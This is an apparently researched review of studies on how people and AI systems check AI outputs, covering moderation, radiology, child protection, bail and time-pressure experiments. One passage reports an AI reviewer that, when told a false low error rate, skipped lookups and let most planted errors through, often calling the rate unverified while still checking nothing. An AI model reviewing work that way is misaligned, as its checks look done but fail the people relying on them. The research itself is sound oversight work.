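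The trial tested the two cues together, so it cannot show which one helped. The traffic light may also work less well outside an experiment, because researchers inserted the errors, and other models may spot inserted errors more easily than the mistakes that AI models tend to share. On a shared mistake, the light could turn green and make the doctor more confident in a wrong answer.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested removing the recommendation altogether. Its results cover 450 people in Germany who looked through a simulated social media feed, reported the illegal posts and chose which law each one broke. A third worked without AI, a third saw one recommended law with a short justification, and a third saw arguments for and against several laws, with none selected in advance. Everyone with AI received correct help on one illegal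 post and misleading help on another.

| Form of AI help | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Median time when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | 86.7% | 46.0% | 204 seconds |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% | 236 seconds |

Showing arguments instead of a single recommendation raised accuracy by 28 points when the AI was wrong. It may have lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right, though that difference could be due to chance. If both figures are correct, showing arguments gives better results overall when the AI errs in more than about 14% of cases, and a single recommendation is better below that rate. The case for showing arguments is therefore weaker when the AI is more accurate, unless the errors that arguments prevent are much more serious than the ones they cause.

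The benefit was largest when the AI favoured a law close to the correct one. It was smaller when the AI favoured an irrelevant law, because people noticed those errors more easily. The method is therefore most useful for plausible mistakes, which a hurried reviewer is also most likely to approve. It also worked where the ranked list of diagnoses failed. One likely reason is that the radiologists' list still put one answer first, while these participants saw objections and had no default to accept.

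Better decisions did not come with better explanations. Trained raters found no reliable difference in the quality of explanations between the three groups, or between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. An auditor who reads only a reviewer's explanation could therefore miss that the reviewer followed bad advice.

The participants were members of the public, not professional moderators. Moderators who handle hundreds of posts a day might stop reading the arguments after the first hour. Participants earned £1.60 plus a bonus of up to £2, which depended partly on classifying posts correctly, and no posts were actually removed. Sekwenz and colleagues excluded people who reported harmless posts, so those who remained may have been more careful than a platform's ordinary users.

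### AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer's checking can depend on how reliable it expects the other system to be. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed short financial briefs containing nine figures from three companies' official filings. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs and gave the model a tool for looking up the true figures one at a time.

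The instructions told the reviewer to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost. By that measure, checking all nine figures is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error. In the main comparison, the reviewer saw 40 briefs, 12 of which (30%) contained an error. When Lijo gave it the true rate, it checked thoroughly and let no errors through. When Lijo falsely told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs, and 9 of the 12 errors reached the final version, so its catch rate fell from 100% to 25%.

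The reviewer corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed an error, and all of its failures came from not looking. Given the rate it had received, skipping the checks was reasonable, as it was for the overloaded reviewers in Bartolucci and Vivo's model. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing. Requiring a fixed number of lookups would be more dependable. When Lijo set the number, one lookup caught 32% of errors, three caught 48% and all nine caught 100%.

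The test also included a case where review was unnecessary. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had drafted the briefs and made no errors of its own in 140 of them. Having Sonnet review Haiku's work corrected nothing, cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

Planted errors are an imperfect substitute for real ones. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), an audit of AI reviewers of scientific papers, points out that studies using planted errors rarely establish that a reviewer could have detected them. Lijo's test avoids this problem because the filings contain every correct figure. But it cannot show whether Sonnet would overlook the mistakes Haiku tends to make, which is the main worry when both models come from the same company. It also covered only one reviewing model and one simple task, in which checking a figure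 takes little judgement.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, published in May 2026, Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals with reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, important and supported by evidence.

GPT-5.2 did best, with 60% of its criticisms meeting all three standards, compared with 48% for the human reviewer the scientists rated highest on each paper. But about 92% of the top human reviewer's criticisms were correct, compared with 82% to 86% for the three AI systems. An editor who relied on an AI review would therefore get more useful points, but would need someone to recognise the false ones.

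The AI reviewers also repeated one another. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from two different AI reviewers, 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with 3% of pairs from two human reviewers. A second AI reviewer therefore adds fewer new criticisms than a second person would. Part of the overlap may come from the instructions, which limited each AI to five criticisms and may have led all three to pick the most obvious problems.

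The study measured how much the reviewers' criticisms overlapped, but nobody knew how many flaws the papers contained, so it gives no catch rate and no measure of how often the AI systems missed the same flaw. The results suggest that replacing one person on a panel of three with an AI reviewer would reduce the variety of criticisms only a little, because an AI reviewer's criticisms overlapped with a human's only slightly more than two humans' criticisms overlapped with each other. They also suggest that replacing all three would reduce it much more. The AI panel commented on 83% of the points in the papers that the human reviewers had criticised, but made only 46% of the humans' criticisms.

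## Experiments on review against the clock

Most of the reviewers in these experiments had time to think. Other experiments have varied how long people get to judge an AI's answer, and their results look contradictory, partly because a short deadline can have several separate effects. It can make people follow the AI more, look at less of the evidence, or let through larger errors without letting through more of them.

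### Following the AI more

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had people look for targets in a simulated drone mission with help from an automated aid. People under time pressure followed the aid more than those who had longer to evaluate its recommendations. This improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

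According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), people in a related experiment by Rice and Keller often ignored a highly reliable aid when they had plenty of time, and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed its advice and did at least as well as the aid. The benefit was smaller when the targets were easy to find.

The deadline therefore seems to have helped by reducing wrongful overrides. Suppose an unhurried reviewer catches 50% of an AI's errors and overrides 10% of its correct answers, while a hurried one catches 30% and overrides 4%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, hurrying raises the share of correct final decisions from 88% to about 93%, still below the AI's 95% without review. If the AI is right only 70% of the time, hurrying lowers the share from 78% to 76%.

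*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested a more modern aid. In the experiment, 129 people saw pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether both showed the same person. They then saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their answer. They did so in 17.7% of cases at 2 seconds and 14.8% at 10 seconds.

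Their final accuracy was about 78% with a 2-second limit and 80% with a 10-second limit, well below the system's own. These totals imply that people ended up rejecting at least one in eight of the system's correct answers at every time limit, even the shortest.

When the system was wrong, people were less accurate the less time they had, partly because their own judgement was worse after a shorter look. Seeing the wrong verdict then cut their accuracy by a further 44% at 2 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. That difference could be due to chance, because the system made only two errors at each time limit. The photographs also disappeared before the verdict arrived, so people could not look again, whereas a passport officer usually could.

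### Looking at less of the evidence

A deadline can harm a review even if it does not make people trust the machine more. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 people 5 or 10 seconds to find a gun or knife in an X-ray of a bag. Participants uncovered the image piece by piece with a mouse, which let the researchers record how much of it they searched. In half the trials, an aid with 85% accuracy signalled whether to expect a weapon.

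People were right 90.4% of the time with 10 seconds and 83.7% with 5. Most of the extra errors were missed weapons. When a bag contained no weapon, people with less time searched less of the image before declaring it safe. People also searched less when they had the aid, but the shorter deadline did not make them depend on it more.

The shorter limit also made people worse at finding weapons in unexpected places. Most of the weapons appeared in the same quarter of the image. With 5 seconds, people were 4.8 percentage points less accurate when the weapon was elsewhere, while with 10 seconds its position made no difference. If reviewers of AI decisions behave similarly, a short deadline will do the most harm when the AI makes an unusual mistake, because they will check only the places where it usually goes wrong.

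More time can reverse the effect if the reviewer knows enough to use it. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course, with an AI's prediction on the screen. They told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, but it was right in only 58% of the test cases. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction to create an error that participants should have been able to notice.

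People rejected 48% of these planted errors with 10 seconds per case and 67% with 25 seconds. On the remaining cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time at every time limit, although it was wrong on a quarter of them. The extra 15 seconds therefore helped people notice errors they had the knowledge to recognise, without making them more suspicious of the AI in general. It did little to help them catch the AI's ordinary mistakes. They caught at most about 40% of those, even if all their disagreements were justified.

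### Larger errors, but not more of them

Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests are unreliable below a certain level. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 experts, nearly all of them pathologists, to make this estimate for 20 images. The experts first worked alone and then, two weeks later, with a real AI system that was very accurate on about half of the images. Both times, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images and no time limit for the others.

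Rosbach and colleagues counted how often a wrong AI estimate led an expert to abandon a correct answer, meaning one that put the sample on the right side of 25% tumour cells. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. But the average error in these estimates was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it doesn't measure how often the experts caught the AI's errors. AI help brought their estimates closer to the truth on average. But when they followed the AI across the 25% threshold, they corrected 29 wrong answers and changed 38 right ones to wrong.

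One way that errors can grow without becoming more frequent is through averaging. Experts tended to settle between their own estimate and the AI's:

final estimate = own estimate + w × (AI's estimate − own estimate)

Here w is the weight given to the AI, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting its answer. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. Suppose an expert correctly estimates 20% and the AI wrongly says 60%. The expert's final answer is about 39% without the countdown and 42% with it. Each counts as one error because it is on the wrong side of the 25% line, but the second error is larger.

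This shift is much smaller than the eight-point gap in the experiment, so the heavier weight probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Chance may explain some of it, because each average comes from only 19 estimates that varied widely. Rosbach and colleagues did not test whether the gap was statistically significant. The evidence that pressure makes people give more weight to the AI is stronger, because it draws on nearly all of the estimates.

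The countdown barely changed the experts' confidence, which averaged 3.65 on a five-point scale without it and 3.63 with it, according to *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), another analysis of the experiment. A hospital therefore could not rely on its pathologists to notice and report that a deadline had made their reviews worse.

### Why the results differ

The experiments used different tasks, and relying on an aid is more rewarding when it is better than its user. Rice and Keller's aid was better than the people who ignored it, but the luggage aid was not better than its users. People were right 88.3% of the time without it and 86.3% with it. Rieger and colleagues suggest this is one reason their participants did not depend on the aid more under pressure. They also note that the earlier experiments used much tighter deadlines, which may have left people little choice but to rely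 on the aid.

| Experiment | Time limit | AI accuracy | AI errors caught | Correct AI answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | 2, 5 or 10 seconds | 92% | Fewer with less time | At least one in eight at every limit |
| Rieger and colleagues | 5 or 10 seconds | 85% | Not measured separately, but people missed more weapons with less time | Not measured separately, but false alarms rose slightly with less time |
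| Rastogi and colleagues | 10 to 25 seconds | 58% | 48% of planted errors at 10 seconds, 67% at 25 | About 10% disagreement on all other cases at every limit |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10 seconds or none | Very accurate on about half the images | No change in how often wrong advice spoiled a correct answer | Not measured separately |

The effect of time pressure also depends on when people see the machine's advice. In two other luggage-screening experiments, people had 4.5 or 9 seconds per X-ray. The shorter limit made them less accurate when they saw the advice before inspecting the bag. When the advice came after the inspection, the shorter limit reduced accuracy only among people working without the machine.

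In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles about prescribing medicine to sick aliens. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without time pressure. Under pressure, people who saw the AI's recommendation before deciding were quicker than those in the other groups, but accepted more of its wrong answers. This difference did not appear without pressure.

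The smaller experiment switched time pressure on and off every five minutes. Once people had worked under pressure, they kept behaving in much the same way after it ended. Experiments that test the same people with and without a deadline may therefore underestimate its effect. In a hospital, habits from a busy hour might also persist into a quiet one.

Some people relied on the AI too much whether or not they were in a hurry, and their behaviour in the first half of the session predicted their behaviour in the second. Swaroop and colleagues suggest making these people decide before they see the AI's answer, to slow them down. Others already did better than either the AI or people working alone, so the same delay might slow them down for little benefit.

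More time can increase reliance on an AI. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied the time people had to study a case and the time they had to make a final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. People with more time for the final decision were more likely to follow the AI. Participants generally stuck to their first answers, so a likely explanation is that reconsidering takes time and a hurried person keeps the answer they already have. The effect of the time for studying the case depended on the task.

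Time pressure can also make people worse overall at using advice. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* describes an experiment in which people assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. Cutting their time from 25 seconds to 12 made them less accurate and increased their workload. A more transparent system improved their accuracy.

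*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that a time limit and the prospect of losing pay both made people judge less accurately, but people rushed under the time limit and took longer when they could lose pay. An employer that fines reviewers for mistakes may therefore get slower reviews that are no more accurate.

### Giving more time to doubtful cases

When time is short, a reviewer could spend less of it on cases where the AI is probably right. Rastogi and colleagues proposed giving each high-confidence case a fixed minimum time and dividing the rest among the low-confidence cases. For example, an engineer with an hour to review ten alarms could spend 2 minutes on each of six high-confidence alarms and 12 minutes on each of the other four.

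They proved that this is the best way to split the time between confident and unsure cases if two conditions hold. Extra time must not make decisions worse when the AI is unsure, and must not make them better when it is confident. The second condition is less plausible, because someone also has to notice the mistakes the AI makes when it is confident.

They then tested the idea on 479 people with the same student predictions and an AI that was right 60% of the time. One group had 25 seconds when the AI was unsure and 10 seconds when it was confident. A second group had the same limits and also saw whether the AI's confidence was high or low. Two comparison groups had the same average time per case, but one had equal time for every case and the other had time assigned at random. A fifth group worked without AI and had 25 seconds for every case.

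The method should help most in cases where the AI was unsure and wrong. People who had extra time and saw the AI's confidence got 43.8% of these cases right, compared with 36% to 38% in the other groups that used AI. Extra time alone made almost no difference. No group saw the AI's confidence without extra time, so seeing the confidence may explain most of the improvement.

People working without the AI got 61.8% of these cases right in the same 25 seconds. The extra time and the label together did not make up for the harm done by seeing the wrong prediction. Across all cases, every group was right 61% to 62% of the time, so the method shifted errors from one kind of case to another without reducing their number.

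Part of the problem was that people given extra time without the label agreed less often with the AI when it was confident. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that seeing long time limits only on the doubtful cases made the AI look worse than it was. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide, since 30% of its confident predictions were wrong. Saketos and colleagues found similarly weak signals when small language models answered medical exam questions. If an AI is often confidently wrong, this method gives reviewers the least time to catch its most dangerous errors.

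### Letting AI speed up the review

Another way to meet a deadline is to let software do part of the reviewer's work. US courts can issue a default judgment against someone who does not respond to a lawsuit. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, staff lawyers have an average of four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in each debt collection case.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a judgment. They found 4% had defects that should have prevented a judgment altogether. The court had granted all 92 requests in one random sample, including 6 with such defects.

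They then built an assistant that recommends whether a case meets each requirement and links to the passages that support its answer. It runs on GPT-4.1, which newer language models have since overtaken. Sixty-six law students checked cases either with or without it and had up to 10 minutes per case. Average accuracy on a requirement rose from about 88% without the assistant to 94% with it, and the time per requirement fell by 26%.

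The students also caught more of the serious defects with the assistant. Of 18 cases in which the creditor had asked for too much money, they caught 11 without the assistant and 17 with it. Of 11 cases that the court should have rejected outright, they caught 8 without it and 9 with it. The share of sound cases they wrongly rejected fell from 18% to 9%. With the assistant, they followed some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but they corrected most of its mistakes.

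Both groups had the same time limit, so the experiment does not show how the assistant would perform in the court's four minutes. Worledge and colleagues think its advantage in catching defects could be larger with so little time, because people without help would have to skip more of the file. But rushed people might stop opening the linked passages. When time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. This may have exaggerated how much the assistant improved accuracy if the unaided students, who were slower, ran out of time more often.

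These results are a reason to question Colorado's rule that AI may not assist in a human review. A reviewer with a long file and little time may miss evidence that software could find in seconds, which would harm people waiting for a decision on a home or a job.

The case for the rule is that the law students were checking a creditor's request, whereas a Colorado reviewer checks a decision that an AI has already influenced. An assistant built on a similar model could repeat the original error and supply a convincing passage to support it. The students sometimes accepted wrong advice even though they used the assistant for only one evening and had little time to become complacent.

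A rule could distinguish between finding evidence and recommending an outcome. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting cut the time needed to read legal complaints by 30%, with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone neither saved time nor improved the work. Highlighting influences what reviewers read but leaves the conclusion to them. Colorado's August draft may already have allowed this.

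### From seconds on a screen to real deadlines

Deadlines of a few seconds are realistic for some jobs. Hua and colleagues report that passport control may aim to process each traveller in 40 to 70 seconds, only part of which is spent comparing faces. For most other reviewers, the experiments are better evidence of how time pressure changes behaviour than of how many errors those reviewers would catch.

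Like the participants, a commander deciding whether to fire on an incoming object may have only seconds, but the commander has trained for the task, works with a crew, and makes a decision that can kill people. In the closest experiment, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, people matched missiles to missions, with tighter timing towards the end. They used the automation more often under pressure, but how they solved the problem did not clearly change. Planning a strike still allows more deliberation than responding to one, so the result is weak evidence about whether a commander would notice that a target is a friendly aircraft.

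A nurse checking an AI's warning rarely faces a countdown. The pressure comes from other patients and interruptions, and the nurse can often postpone one task to finish another. Rosbach and colleagues make a similar point about pathologists, whose deadlines come from the number of samples waiting rather than a time limit on each one. A nurse also has to remember to return to an unfinished check after an interruption, and none of these experiments tested that kind of remembering.

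Participants in the experiments had all the relevant evidence on the screen, but the on-call engineer may need to reach a contractor to find out whether a login is legitimate. Another 15 seconds with the same logs would not help with that. The factory could learn more from unannounced drills, in which it plants mistaken alarms at night and measures how long the engineer takes to get the missing information and whether they make the right decision.

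## Field studies of second readers, judges and caseworkers

Researchers who study professionals at work cannot plant errors in a real patient's scan, so they usually have to judge from later events whether an override was right. This is easiest in breast cancer screening, because many missed cancers later cause symptoms. Radiologists in breast screening were also reviewing each other's work long before AI arrived.

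### How double reading works

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in Germany. Both radiologists first read the images independently. If neither sees anything suspicious, the woman gets the all-clear. If at least one does, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, and the clinic recalls the woman for more tests only if the suspicion remains. In England, a third reader or a small group settles disagreements, which is called arbitration.

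Diagnostic Imaging reports the results of two-reader screening for 805,206 women in England. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of the women, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. Arbitration reduced the share recalled to 4.08%. The second reader spotted 627 cancers that the first reader missed, about 9% of the 7,055 cancers.

Double reading with arbitration therefore found more cancers and recalled fewer women than a single reader would have. In the factory example, a second engineer who could block a cut on their own nearly doubled wrongful overrides. Arbitration avoids this because either reader can raise a doubt but neither can settle a disputed case alone. The cancers that only the second reader found were smaller and of lower grade on average, so finding them may be worth less than their number suggests.

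English screening centres differ in whether the second reader can see the first reader's verdict. Records of 1.1 million women screened between 2012 and 2014 suggest that seeing it makes the second reader more likely to agree to a recall. At women's first screenings, the second reader agreed with about 75% of the first reader's recall decisions when they were visible and 70% when they were hidden. Hiding the verdict made no difference when the first reader saw nothing suspicious.

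Centres that hid the first reader's verdict from the second reader recalled slightly fewer women after arbitration (3.96% against 4.16%) and found about the same number of cancers. But the centres were not randomly assigned, and first readers also recalled fewer women at the centres that hid their verdicts, so other differences between centres probably explain part of the gap.

### MASAI: AI decides how many people look

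Reading every scan twice is expensive, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the scans that need a second reader. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a procedure in which an AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the scan without the AI's marks, then looked at the places it had marked as suspicious. A radiologist always made the final decision.

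*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

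| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening, as a share of these and interval cancers | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. The difference in interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, could be due to chance. The largest plausible increase was 18%, so the trial met its goal of showing that AI support would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%.

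The number of extra cancers found is harder to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. The next screening would have found some of them, and finding those earlier may help. Others might never have caused harm, and treating them would be a drawback of the method. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never do.

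MASAI is also a large test of a referral rule. In the first 80,000 women, 7% of the scans in the AI-supported group had a score of 10, and these contained 208 of the 244 cancers found. Radiologists found six cancers in scans with scores of 1 to 7, about one for every 5,000 scans read. A second reading of those scans would have taken a lot of time for very little benefit.

Laboratory studies found that wrong AI suggestions misled even experienced radiologists, and the Swedish radiologists could see the AI's score throughout. Lång and colleagues showed them the score deliberately, expecting a low score to discourage needless recalls and a high one to make radiologists more alert. The false alarm rate stayed the same, so the scores did not lead radiologists to recall more healthy women. But we cannot tell from the trial how often a radiologist missed a cancer because the score was low.

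Lång and colleagues warn that readers may come to rely too much on the AI. All the reading took place at one unit with one AI product, and 14 of the unit's 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. The trial tested the scores, the marks and the referral rule together, so a hospital that adopted only one of them might not get the same result.

### PRAIM: more women, weaker evidence

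Eisemann and colleagues' German study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women, 119 radiologists and 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every scan. The AI tagged about 57% of scans as clearly normal. It also had a "safety net", which alerted radiologists after they judged a scan normal if the AI classified it as highly suspicious. The radiologist could then change the verdict or reject the alert.

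After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group. The AI group also had slightly fewer recalls. These results resemble MASAI's, but they depend heavily on the adjustment because the radiologists chose which scans to read with the AI.

The radiologists could see the "normal" tag before choosing which software to use. Some read the tagged scans in the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had a better zoom function. Scans with cancer were therefore more likely to end up in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this during the study and had to change their planned analysis.

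The researchers adjusted for which radiologists read each scan and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. The adjustment increased the AI group's lead in cancers found from 8% to 18%. Before the adjustment, the AI group also had more recalls than the comparison group (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4), but afterwards it had slightly fewer (37.4 against 38.3). Several checks supported the adjusted figures, but radiologists may also have chosen to use the software for reasons that the adjustment missed. MASAI avoided this problem by assigning scans at random.

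PRAIM gives a rare count of disagreements between radiologists and AI. In the AI group, radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts they saw, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also sent 8,032 scans that the AI had tagged as normal to a consensus conference, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. A recall after an accepted alert was therefore about 36 times as likely to find cancer as a recall that went against a "normal" tag.

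Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged scans. The AI group would still have had 17% more cancers found than the comparison group, and 15% fewer recalls. This makes a strong case for spending less time on those scans, but the 20 women whose cancers the radiologists found in them would have been told their scans were clear. The radiologists already spent a median of only 16 seconds on each tagged scan, compared with 30 on untagged scans and 99 on those with alerts.

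Another approach is to have the AI read scans independently, as a second radiologist would. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which radiologists did not see the AI's results when they read the scans. If the AI rated a scan's risk high enough, the scan went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Eisemann and colleagues report that in that study, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls.

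A UK trial is now testing the same replacement on a much larger scale. It will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### Call workers and a faulty risk score

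Workers at the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. If the estimated risk that the child would need to leave home was high enough, a worker could decide against an investigation only with a supervisor's approval.

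The county later discovered that some of the scores were wrong because the software had read a zero in certain records where the family had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones that workers had seen. The fault made their study close to an experiment with planted errors, but in real cases.

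The workers often made the right decision even when the score they saw was too low. When they saw a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. If a family's correct score would have required a supervisor's approval to close the case, workers were about as likely to investigate whatever score they saw.

The workers did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the system marked as needing a supervisor's approval, and still investigated 57% of those it marked by mistake. Some of this caution may have been sensible, because an unnecessary investigation does less harm than missing an abused child.

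De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers succeeded mainly because they could still open the original records, which were correct. The workers had also heard the call. A worker only had to notice that the family's situation looked worse than the score implied, even without realising that the software was faulty. These workers had learned to judge cases before the software existed, and new staff who have always had a score may not be able to do the same.

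The corrected score is also only a prediction, so agreeing with it does not prove that a decision was right, though later events provide some support. Among the families investigated after a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those with an underestimated score later received services, compared with 15% of the others. But most of the errors were small, and the study cannot show what happened to the children whose cases the workers closed.

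### Two child protection trials

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in another American county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning and had a few minutes to decide whether to investigate each report. For a random set of families, the teams could also consult a score that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. The teams consulted the score in at least 73% of these decisions and were free to ignore it.

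Children in the group with the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall. Admissions are a good measure because hospitals treat injured children whether or not the agency has investigated them, and because the measure does not depend on the social workers' opinion of their own decisions.

The teams investigated more of the children who later proved to be at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health, and they did not simply choose the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score made it easier to piece together a family's history, which left them more attention for recent changes. A family with a long record but a stable home may need an investigation less than one whose situation has suddenly worsened.

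The trial compared teams of social workers who had the score with teams who did not, so it does not directly show whether the teams improved on the algorithm. Grimon and Mills could not let the algorithm decide alone, for legal and practical reasons, so they estimated what it would have done. They concluded that the teams with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have alone. That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on their estimate rather than on random assignment.

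A second trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, found a different response. It covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a score alongside the usual case records. Foster care placements and services increased for the children with the highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

Part of that fall may reflect the placements, because a child who has left home is no longer exposed to the same family. Neither trial found that the score widened racial disparities, though Black children made up only 4% of Grimon and Mills's sample. In the group without the score, Black children were much more likely than others to face an investigation. Teams with the score investigated fewer of the Black children whose predicted risk was low.

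### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

Many American courts give judges a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a crime if released before trial. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that these scores have reduced detention less than their supporters hoped, largely because judges vary widely in how often they follow the scores. In Kentucky, judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

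It is hard to tell whether such overrides are mistakes. Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 100 people and the judge detains them all. If 60 of them would have committed crimes, the overrides prevented a lot of harm, but if only 5 would have, most of the detentions were pointless. The court's records look the same either way, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released.

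In a 2023 working paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The court they studied assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so each judge saw similar defendants. The most lenient judges released people whom stricter colleagues would have detained, and those people's behaviour shows roughly what the stricter judges had prevented. The estimate depends on extrapolating from the lenient judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everybody.

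By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of their overrides were no better than random, like those of the engineer who blocked proposed cuts without reading the logs. The other 10% of judges were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They seemed to make better use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, while the weaker judges overreacted to striking details.

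These results suggest choosing reviewers by their record rather than giving all judges the same discretion or none. However, a court would need many decisions by each judge to tell skill from luck, and it would have to assume that the measured outcome is the right goal. A judge may detain someone to protect a particular witness, for example, and a general measure of accuracy could count that as an error.

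Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge received a risk score and a recommendation in some cases and neither in others. The first results, published in 2023, showed that the recommendations made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. Ben-Michael and colleagues later analysed the same trial and found that the algorithm's recommendations alone would generally have been less accurate than the judge's decisions.

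That seems to contradict the finding that most judges' overrides make things worse. But as Grimon and Mills point out, Imai and colleagues evaluated only one judge. If judges vary as much as Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found, a study of one judge could easily involve an unusually good one. The two courts also used different algorithms and had different defendants.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

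None of these studies varied how long professionals had for each case. The best field evidence on that is the study Naito cites, Frakes and Wasserman (2017), which looked at US patent examiners and did not involve AI. After promotions cut the time they had for each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and weaker ones.

Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through their promotions, which rules out the explanation that lenient examiners were more likely to be promoted. Promotion also changes an examiner's experience and status, which could affect their decisions. But more experience should make examiners better at finding earlier inventions, so it does not easily explain why they searched for them less.

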